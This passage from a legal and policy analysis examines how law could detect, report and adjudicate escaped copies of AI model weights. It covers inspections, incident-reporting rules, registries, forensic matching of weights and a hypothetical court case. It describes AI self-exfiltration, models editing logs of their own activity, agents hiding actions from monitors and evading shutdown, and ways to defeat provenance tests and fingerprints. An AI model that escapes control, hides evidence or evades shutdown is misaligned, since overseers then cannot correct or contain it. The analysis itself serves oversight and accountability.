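Perez recommends keeping essential records where an AI agent cannot change them. This is especially important after a suspected self-exfiltration, because the model might have been able to edit the logs of its own activity. He also cites a warning in Anthropic's safety policy that AI systems could end up doing much of the analysis behind risk assessments while being able to obscure evidence. Inspectors should not rely on the model they are investigating to summarize the logs.

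#### What outsiders can see now

Current laws let outsiders see little of this evidence. S.B. 53, as published by AGORA, requires a large developer to publish its safety framework and, for each new frontier model, summarise its risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part. It does not require an independent security audit. A developer may remove details from these documents to protect its cybersecurity, but must keep the removed information for five years. Publishing those details could help a thief, but without them the public cannot check the precautions.

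Connecticut will run a pilot from 2027 to 2030 in which it can approve up to five independent organisations to assess whether AI models meet standards for reducing risk. According to Perez, participation is voluntary, and the organisations cannot demand access from a company that does not take part. Their findings can be used as evidence in some private lawsuits over injury or property damage, but not in the state's own civil or administrative enforcement.

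The EU has stronger powers. Its scientific panel of independent experts can issue an alert if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The European Commission can then demand access to the model, but the panel cannot do so itself.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that independent evaluators work inside leading AI companies, with the same access as employees and a right to publish. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI followed. An evaluator who stays for months would probably learn much more than an auditor on a short visit, because the evaluator could watch unannounced drills, compare the inventory with the machines in use, and hear about problems from staff.

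However, Perez points out that the arrangement is voluntary and contractual, so a company might be able to end it when the evaluators become inconvenient. Employee-level access may also be too narrow, because a well-secured developer keeps most employees away from the weights and security logs. The contracts should let evaluators read the logs but not copy the weights.

Six companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. It recommends that each company have an independent external auditor or evaluator, along with internal controls, an internal team and a board committee. It too is voluntary, and Perez notes that it does not mention halting an AI system.

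Employees may know about a copy missing from the inventory. California and Connecticut prohibit frontier developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk. A forgotten backup might not meet that standard, so a shutdown law should also protect employees who report false or incomplete inventories.

### Why nobody can prove that no outside copy exists

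Barnett calls verifiable deletion of model weights an unsolved problem. Developers normally train a frontier model using many copies of its weights on different hardware, and they save many checkpoints. An inspector would have to account for all of these and any copies made after training.

Even records that nobody can alter might not be enough to verify compliance. Barnett warns that someone could extract weights through a side-channel attack, which infers secret data from physical signals such as a chip's power use. The developer could do this more easily than an outsider because it has the hardware. Monitoring also cannot reveal a theft that happened before the monitoring began.

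Barnett cites the START nuclear arms treaties as a precedent for inspections between rival states, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks under them despite deep distrust. But model weights are much harder for inspectors to find than missiles, even with the same access, because someone can copy them in a few hours and hide the copy in a drawer.

US regulators have already ordered companies to delete models. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete models developed using its users' facial data. A 2024 court order in an FTC case required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete models derived from photographs and videos it had collected for facial recognition. Perez notes that both orders relied on the company's statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that it had deleted the material. This penalty discourages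 executives from lying, but an honest executive who doesn't know that a copy was stolen can still swear that every known copy has been deleted.

#### What partial evidence can support

It is easier to prove that an outside copy exists than to prove that none does. Investigators can prove that one exists by finding the model running on a stranger's server. A search that finds nothing can still lower the estimated probability of an escape.

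Suppose investigators initially think there is a 10% chance that the weights have escaped. They examine the developer's logs and traffic records, which would reveal 80% of escapes and produce no false alarms, and find nothing. The probability of an escape then falls to about 2%. If the records would reveal only 30% of escapes, it falls only to about 7%.

The result of an inspection depends heavily on the quality of the records. An inspector should report which sites and dates the records cover and which kinds of escape they could reveal. For example, the inspector could report finding no sign of a network transfer from four named sites since January, which others can check. Concluding that no copy exists outside the developer's control would go beyond the evidence. Records are most useful if they begin before training, because no copy could have been stolen before they started.

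Investigators could also look beyond the developer by searching criminal marketplaces for the weights or asking cloud companies about suspicious accounts. Barnett suggests looking for hidden data centres using satellite images, analysis of power infrastructure, and records of chip sales. These methods could find a large secret facility, but they would probably miss 13 GPUs in an office or a file on a disconnected hard drive.

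### What incident reports add

If a developer already knows that a copy has escaped, the authorities need a report more than an inspection. Current rules do not always require such a report.

| Instrument | Does an escape without injury count? | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| S.B. 53 | Only if the model deceived its developer in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery | California's Office of Emergency Services |
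| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | 72 hours | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Yes, if it is a serious cybersecurity breach, which can include self-exfiltration | Five days after the company becomes aware | The EU's AI Office |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Yes, if the model gained unauthorised access to its weights outside testing; theft by a person does not count | 15 days after the company becomes aware | DHS |

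S.B. 53 and the RAISE Act shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. In that case, the developer must inform an appropriate authority, such as the police. S.B. 53's reporting duty applies to any developer that has trained a sufficiently large model, regardless of revenue.

The injury requirement can delay a report for months. If a thief steals the weights in January and first uses them to injure someone in June, the theft does not become reportable under S.B. 53 until June, after the thief has had five months to make copies. The developer then has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it, or 24 hours if it discovers that more people are in imminent danger.

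Self-exfiltration can also go unreported. If an engineer mistakenly gave a model permission to copy its weights, the model might send them to a rented server without deceiving anyone. If nobody was hurt either, neither state law would require a report. The EU Code probably would if the incident was a serious cybersecurity breach.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows how uncertain it can be whether AI agents deceived their developer. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined the incident under S.B. 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which define a reportable incident in the same way. They thought OpenAI's agents had arguably deceived the company, but the agents might simply have used every available means to complete their task. The exception for tests probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking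 ability, not to provoke this kind of deception. The hardest requirement to meet was that the incident demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. They concluded that the laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report it.

A developer may need a long investigation to find out whether its model deceived it or increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena argue that a law should not require a developer to have this information before reporting, because reports are supposed to produce it. They recommend requiring reports of model theft and loss of control even when nobody has been harmed. If a full report would interfere with the response to the incident, the developer could send a simple notice first and the details later.

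A broader rule would produce some false alarms, but a short confidential notice is a small burden compared with losing several months in a search for stolen weights. The rule would also make the absence of a report more informative. At present, an official who receives no report can't conclude that no weights have escaped, because the developer may know about an escape it doesn't have to report.

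S.B. 53 requires a report to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description and whether it involved internal use of the model. A report of an escape should also identify the version of the model, where the weights went and which copies the developer has stopped. These details would let the authorities begin a search without first demanding more information.

### Registering agents and copies

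A government could require companies to register AI agents or copies of their weights. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a registry that links each AI system to at least one legally responsible person or organisation. Software would check an agent's actions against its legal permissions while the agent worked. Their definition of an AI agent includes copies an agent makes of itself. They also argue that organisations should admit only registered agents to their systems.

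A register of agents would help a company that discovers an unfamiliar agent on its network. If the agent is registered, the company knows whom to contact, and if not, it can refuse access. But the register does not show where the weights are, because one copy of the weights can serve thousands of agents and a stored backup may serve none.

A separate register could list every authorised copy of a private model's weights and the machine that holds it. It could also record the file's hash, a short code calculated from the contents. If the register was up to date, a cloud company that found a file with a matching hash on an unlisted machine would have strong evidence of an escape without having to contact the developer.

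Changing even one weight would produce a different hash, so this method would miss derivatives. It would also be impractical for published models. The register would be valuable to thieves, since it would show where the weights of every leading private model are stored. Cloud companies should therefore be able to check whether a particular machine has permission to hold a file, but not browse the full list.

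A thief would not register a stolen copy, and an escaped agent might use a registered agent's stolen credentials. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework among its limits, and warn that unregistered agents that can copy themselves could contribute to broad economic instability. Registration would be most useful when an escaped copy needed a bank account, a rented server or something else from a business that checked the register. A copy that ran on its holder's own computers might never encounter such a check.

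## How a court would decide a case about an escaped copy

No court is known to have decided a case about an escaped AI model. Perez points out that US law does not settle who is responsible when an attempt to stop an AI system fails or comes too late. A hypothetical case shows which facts would matter.

Suppose Congress has passed the AI Kill Switch Act as introduced. On 1 March, DHS orders a developer to shut down its most capable model because the model's agents have been hiding their actions from the company's monitors. The developer stops every copy it knows of and confirms the next day that it has complied. On 1 December, investigators trace an attack on a Californian hospital group to a rented server in another country, where they find a working copy of a very similar model. The attack cost the hospitals $40 million. The hosting company gives the investigators a copy of the server's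 disks and switches the server off, but nobody can find the customer who rented it.

DHS tries to fine the developer for disobeying the order. The hospitals sue it in a federal court in California for negligence under state law. DHS and the hospitals each have to show that their claims are more likely true than not, the usual standard in American civil cases.

### Is it the developer's model?

If the file on the server were identical to the developer's, matching hashes would be enough to identify it as a copy. But if somebody has fine-tuned it, the hashes will differ, and investigators will need to compare the two sets of weights. They have the server's set from its disks, and the developer should still have the original because the order required the company to preserve it.

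#### Comparing the weights

Comparing the weights directly provides the best evidence. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents tests of whether two models began training from separate random starting points. The order of a neural network's units within a layer is arbitrary and depends on that starting point. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but normally doesn't change their order. An examiner can therefore pair each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and check whether the pairs are in the same order. The examiner can then calculate how likely that much agreement would be if the models were unrelated.

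The researchers compared 21 published models and correctly identified all 69 related pairs among them. In several cases, the calculated chance of a coincidence was below one in 10^307. The test still worked on a model whose further training amounted to over a third of the original's training. They also used it to confirm that Miqu, a leaked model from Mistral, was related to Meta's Llama 2.

A thief can defeat this test by shuffling the units, which does not change what the model does. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test that works whatever order the units are in. It still recognised related models after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch, but it does not give an exact probability of coincidence.

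Some other methods would be dangerous to rely on. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six on 56 models from seven families. Two that compare weights missed 8.3% and 6.1% of related pairs but never matched unrelated models. Three that compare the models' internal activity found every related pair but wrongly matched 71.4%, 97.9% and 100% of unrelated pairs. A stricter threshold would have reduced these false matches, at the risk of missing real ones. The paper's own method made no mistakes on 770 pairs, but those pairs all came from the same seven families, so another laboratory should repeat the test before a court relies on the method.

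Even after a clear match, a developer that built its model on a published one could still argue that the foreign copy may descend from the published model instead, since the test detects any shared ancestry. The examiner should therefore compare the foreign copy with the published model too.

The developer could also argue that somebody mixed up the files. A mix-up is far more likely than a coincidence with odds of one in 10^307. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026), a study of the traces that models leave on computers, advises investigators to record every step from copying the disk to the final analysis. Here, that record has to begin with the foreign hosting company.

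#### Comparing behaviour

If the hosting company had refused to hand over the disks, the investigators might have had only the model's answers to work with. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that sends two models the same random prompts and checks whether they produce the same next word more often than unrelated models do. In trials on more than 600 models, when the test reported that two models were related, it was right 90–95% of the time, and it found 80–90% of the related models.

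Up to one reported match in ten was therefore wrong, a high error rate for evidence that could cost a company millions. The models were also small, with at most 4 billion parameters, and nobody had tried to disguise them. *Stemma* (2026), a more recent test of this kind, likewise assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect model to evade it, though a thief might well do so.

A developer can prepare better evidence by planting a fingerprint, which means training the model to give a secret answer to a secret question. But fine-tuning can remove the fingerprint. In the *DNF* (2026) experiments, one planted fingerprint disappeared completely after fine-tuning, while another still worked every time. *KinGuard* (2026) tested what appears to be a version of the second fingerprint and found it unreliable. *KinGuard* and *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) each introduce fingerprints that survived merging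 with another model.

A surviving fingerprint would be strong evidence, but a missing one would prove little. Fingerprints could also help show who lost a copy, but only if the developer had planted a different one in each partner's copy. Comparing weights cannot show who lost the copy if several companies hold identical files.

*SELF* (2025), a paper on another fingerprinting method, warns that a dishonest accuser can choose inputs that make an unrelated model appear to match. A neutral expert should therefore choose the test questions, or the developer should deposit them with a third party before any dispute.

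#### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical pattern in the text a model produces. For many watermarks, the software that runs the model creates this pattern by slightly favouring certain words. A thief who runs the weights with other software can leave the watermark out, so its absence would not clear the developer.

Watermarks have also performed badly as evidence. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, tested three methods on 30 watermarked texts each. The detectors missed 70%, 80% and 83% of the unaltered texts. After paraphrasing, they missed at least 98% of the texts they had first detected. One detector also flagged 5.4% of paraphrased human writing as watermarked. These were small tests of particular settings, and Tamim and Khan cite a larger study in which one of the methods detected 99.8% of unaltered text. But paraphrasing greatly reduced detection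 in that study too.

Federal judges use the *Daubert* factors to decide whether to admit scientific evidence. The five factors include whether a method has a known error rate and whether experts generally accept it. None of the three watermarks satisfied more than two of them. A comparison of weights would have a much better chance of being admitted, although the method is still new to the courts.

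Even if the weights match and the records are sound, the hospitals have to prove that this copy carried out the attack. Arbel and colleagues note that a single AI agent may use several models, so the server's logs need to show that the harmful commands came from this copy.

### When did the copy leave?

The foreign copy descends from a version that the developer finished on 20 February, and the hosting company's records show that the customer uploaded it on 15 March. It therefore left at some point in those 23 days, and could have done so before or after the order of 1 March.

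If the copy escaped on 25 February, it was already outside the developer's control when DHS issued the order. The developer could then have fully carried out the order and truthfully confirmed that it had done so, at least on the narrower reading of "shut down such technology".

If the copy left on 10 March, the developer controlled it on the day of the order, but the outcome depends on how it left. A thief could have copied a stored file that nobody was running. In that case, the developer would have stopped the model as ordered, and the order required the developer to keep the file.

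A model has to be running to copy its own weights out of the developer's control, so if it does this after a shutdown order, that is good evidence that the shutdown was incomplete. The developer could rebut that evidence only by showing that something else made the copy, such as another model or an ordinary program.

If nobody can establish the date, DHS might argue from probability. If the copy was equally likely to leave on any of the 23 days, the chance that it left after the order is 61%, because 14 of those days came after the order. But the developer may have tightened its security after the order, so the days were probably not equally risky. Courts are also reluctant to decide cases on probability alone. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a bus forced a driver into a parked car, and Massachusetts's highest court refused to hold a bus company liable merely because it ran the only licensed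 line on that street.

Even if DHS proved the date of 10 March, it would also have to show that a copy was still running under the developer's control.

### Which duty did the developer break?

Suppose the investigators also find that a single engineer's account could copy the weights throughout the 23 days, although the developer's security plan required two people to approve every copy. The developer's network records might show whether anyone used the account to copy the weights, but the company routinely deletes them after 60 days.

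| Duty | What DHS or the hospitals must prove | Does the date matter? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown duty | A copy that the developer controlled kept running after the order | Yes | The developer wins, unless the model copied itself out after the order |
| Containment with reasonable care | The developer was careless, and this let the copy out and led to the harm | Only if security changed during the 23 days | The hospitals win if they can link the escape to the engineer's account |
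| Strict liability | The developer's model escaped and this copy caused the harm | No | The hospitals win |

Under the shutdown duty, DHS can easily show that its order covered the developer and the model, but not that a copy under the developer's control kept running. The copy that kept running was in the foreign data centre, and the developer had no lawful way to stop it. If the developer confirmed that no copy was running anywhere, that statement was false, but an honest mistake would not be a crime, because federal law punishes false statements to the government only if they are knowing and wilful.

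DHS has a better claim about the missing records. Under the bill as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, an emergency order requires the developer to preserve the model's "telemetry" as well as its weights, but the bill does not define "telemetry". If the term includes network records from the servers that held the weights, the developer broke the order in April and May by letting its software delete those records, and DHS could win on that claim even if it lost on the copy.

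The hospitals do not need the order for their negligence case. The missing second approval on the engineer's account is strong evidence of carelessness, because the developer had already decided that the weights needed one. But the hospitals must also prove that the missing approval made a difference. It probably did if the thief used that account, but a second approval would not have stopped a thief who took over the storage server directly.

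Strict liability would remove this problem, but a legislature would first have to create it.

### Is the escape itself evidence of fault?

The hospitals might argue that a careful company does not lose its model. American courts sometimes accept this reasoning under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). The doctrine comes from an English case, *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passer-by. He could not say what had gone wrong inside, but barrels do not normally fall out of warehouses unless somebody is careless.

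A plaintiff usually has to show that this kind of accident seldom happens without carelessness, and that the defendant controlled whatever caused it. The first requirement depends on how often careful developers lose models, which nobody knows. The second is harder to meet if partners also held the weights.

Suppose one developer in five is careless and has a 10% chance of losing a model in a given year. If careful developers have a 1% chance, about 71% of escapes come from careless ones, so an escape is fairly good evidence of fault. If careful developers have a 5% chance, only a third of escapes come from careless ones. Too few cases are known to estimate these rates well, so a court should not treat an escape alone as proof of fault. It could reasonably infer fault when there is evidence of how the copy escaped, for example if a thief entered through a server with no password.

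#### Missing logs

The deleted records are a separate problem because they might have shown how the copy left. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, if a party loses electronic records that it should have kept for a lawsuit and nothing can replace them, the judge can reduce the disadvantage to the other side. But the judge can tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive the other side of them. Routine deletion alone probably does not prove that intent.

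California's courts have sometimes gone further. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from surgery with an injured shoulder, and the state's supreme court allowed him to call on the doctors and nurses to explain the injury. The hospitals are in a similar position to the patient because they cannot see inside the developer's network. But a developer may know nothing about a theft, whereas somebody in an operating theatre probably knows how a patient was injured.

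A containment law could require developers to keep access and traffic records for several years and store a protected copy of them elsewhere. If the records for the relevant dates were missing, the developer would have to prove that its precautions were working or that better ones would not have prevented the escape. The hospitals would still have to prove the model's identity and the harm, because the evidence for both is on the foreign server.

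Such a rule would be harsh on a developer if an intruder erased its logs, but the protected copy of the logs should normally prevent this. Without the rule, a developer that keeps poor records would have an advantage over one whose good records reveal its mistakes.

### The developer's defences

The developer will probably blame the thief. Another person's crime can relieve a careless party of liability for the harm, but usually not when the risk of that crime is the reason the conduct was careless. Companies protect weights largely to prevent theft, so the theft alone does not excuse the developer. The developer needs to show that a reasonable company could not have stopped this thief. That argument is strong if an intelligence service used an unknown software flaw, but weak if the thief used the engineer's account.

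If the engineer stole the weights, the developer may not be automatically liable for the theft, because employers are generally not liable for thefts that employees commit for their own purposes. The developer would still be liable for its own carelessness in letting one person copy the weights.

The outcome changes if a customer lost the copy. Suppose the developer had licensed the weights to a bank and kept the right to require the bank to stop using them. The developer would then have controlled the bank's copy on 1 March, and would have broken the order if it never told the bank to stop. In the negligence case, the hospitals would ask whether the developer had made the bank protect the weights and checked that it did. If the developer had to pay, it might recover some of the money from the bank under their contract.

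The developer could also argue that it followed an approved standard. American courts usually treat compliance as evidence of care, but not as a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not having working radios to receive storm warnings, even though such radios were not yet standard equipment on tugs. The AI Kill Switch Act would require DHS to publish voluntary standards within 180 days. These would cover shutting models down, so following them would not show that the developer had protected the weights.

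Making compliance with a standard a complete defence would encourage companies to meet the standard and then stop improving. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, as saying that regulation could create "a sort of false baseline of safety" in this way. Under a fairer rule, a court would presume that a developer took reasonable care if an independent audit covered the date of the escape, but the hospitals could prove otherwise.

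Finally, the developer might argue that the model acted on its own. Monique Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith, says in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that some states will not accept this defence. California's A.B. 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The argument is also weak because a containment duty exists partly to stop a model from copying itself.

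A.B. 316 still lets the developer dispute causation and foreseeability. The developer could argue that the attack resulted from the unknown customer's fine-tuning and that its own model would have refused. Experts could test whether the preserved original refuses. Even if it does, the hospitals could reply that it was easy to foresee that a thief would remove such refusals.

### Fines, damages and orders to help

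The U.S. House of Representatives bill allows fines of up to $2 million for each day of an ordinary violation and $20 million for each day a company violates an emergency order. If the court adopts the literal reading, the developer had to stop the foreign copy too. The maximum fine for the 275 days from 1 March to 1 December would then be $5.5 billion at the emergency-order rate, more than 130 times the hospitals' loss.

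DHS would probably impose much less. The bill requires it to consider the violation's seriousness and length, how much the company was to blame, any previous violations, good-faith efforts to comply, whether the company disclosed the violation voluntarily, and anything else that justice requires. A developer that stopped every copy it could and did not know about the foreign copy could make a good case for a very small fine. The engineer's account would count against the developer only if DHS treated poor security as part of the developer's blame for failing to shut the model down.

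The bill's cure clause could remove the fine entirely. It excuses minor violations and technical defects corrected within 30 days of discovery. An attack that cost $40 million is hardly minor, but the developer could call the faulty account permissions a technical defect. If it discovered the copy on 1 December and the hosting company switched the server off the same day, the developer could claim that the violation had been cured. If that claim succeeded, the developer would owe no fine for the 275 days before the discovery.

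The fine could therefore be anything from zero to $5.5 billion, depending largely on what counts as a "technical defect". Congress should limit the clause to defects that cause no serious harm.

#### Does a daily fine make sense?

A daily fine pressures somebody to act. It works if the developer has left its own servers running, because the developer can end the fine by switching them off. But the developer cannot switch off a copy on an unknown machine, so the total fine depends on how well the thief hides the copy rather than on how badly the developer behaved.

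US courts recognise a similar limit in civil contempt, where they can fine people to make them obey an order. In *United States v. Rylander* (1983), the Supreme Court noted that a person can defend against civil contempt by showing that they currently cannot comply. The AI Kill Switch Act has no such explicit defence, so the developer would have to rely on the good-faith factor.

The threat of a daily fine encourages developers to protect their weights in advance, but a fixed penalty for a careless escape would do the same without depending on how long the copy stayed hidden. The fixed penalty could also be set higher to account for escapes that nobody discovers. If only one in four is discovered and the average harm is $40 million, a penalty of $160 million would make the developer's expected penalty per escape equal the average harm. Prompt reporting should reduce this penalty, as it would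 reduce the removal costs discussed earlier.

A fixed penalty paid to the government would not compensate the hospitals. The bill does not give victims a right to sue, so the hospitals would have to seek damages under state law. Damages match the harm better than a fixed penalty does, but only when victims can prove where an attack came from and the developer can afford to pay.

A penalty or damages would not help find any other copies that the unknown customer might have made. The bill lets DHS ask the Attorney General to sue for "appropriate relief", which could include ordering the developer to help with the search. A judge could require the developer to examine the foreign copy, hand over its remaining records and help cloud companies recognise the model. If the developer refused, a daily fine would make sense, because the developer could end it by starting to help.
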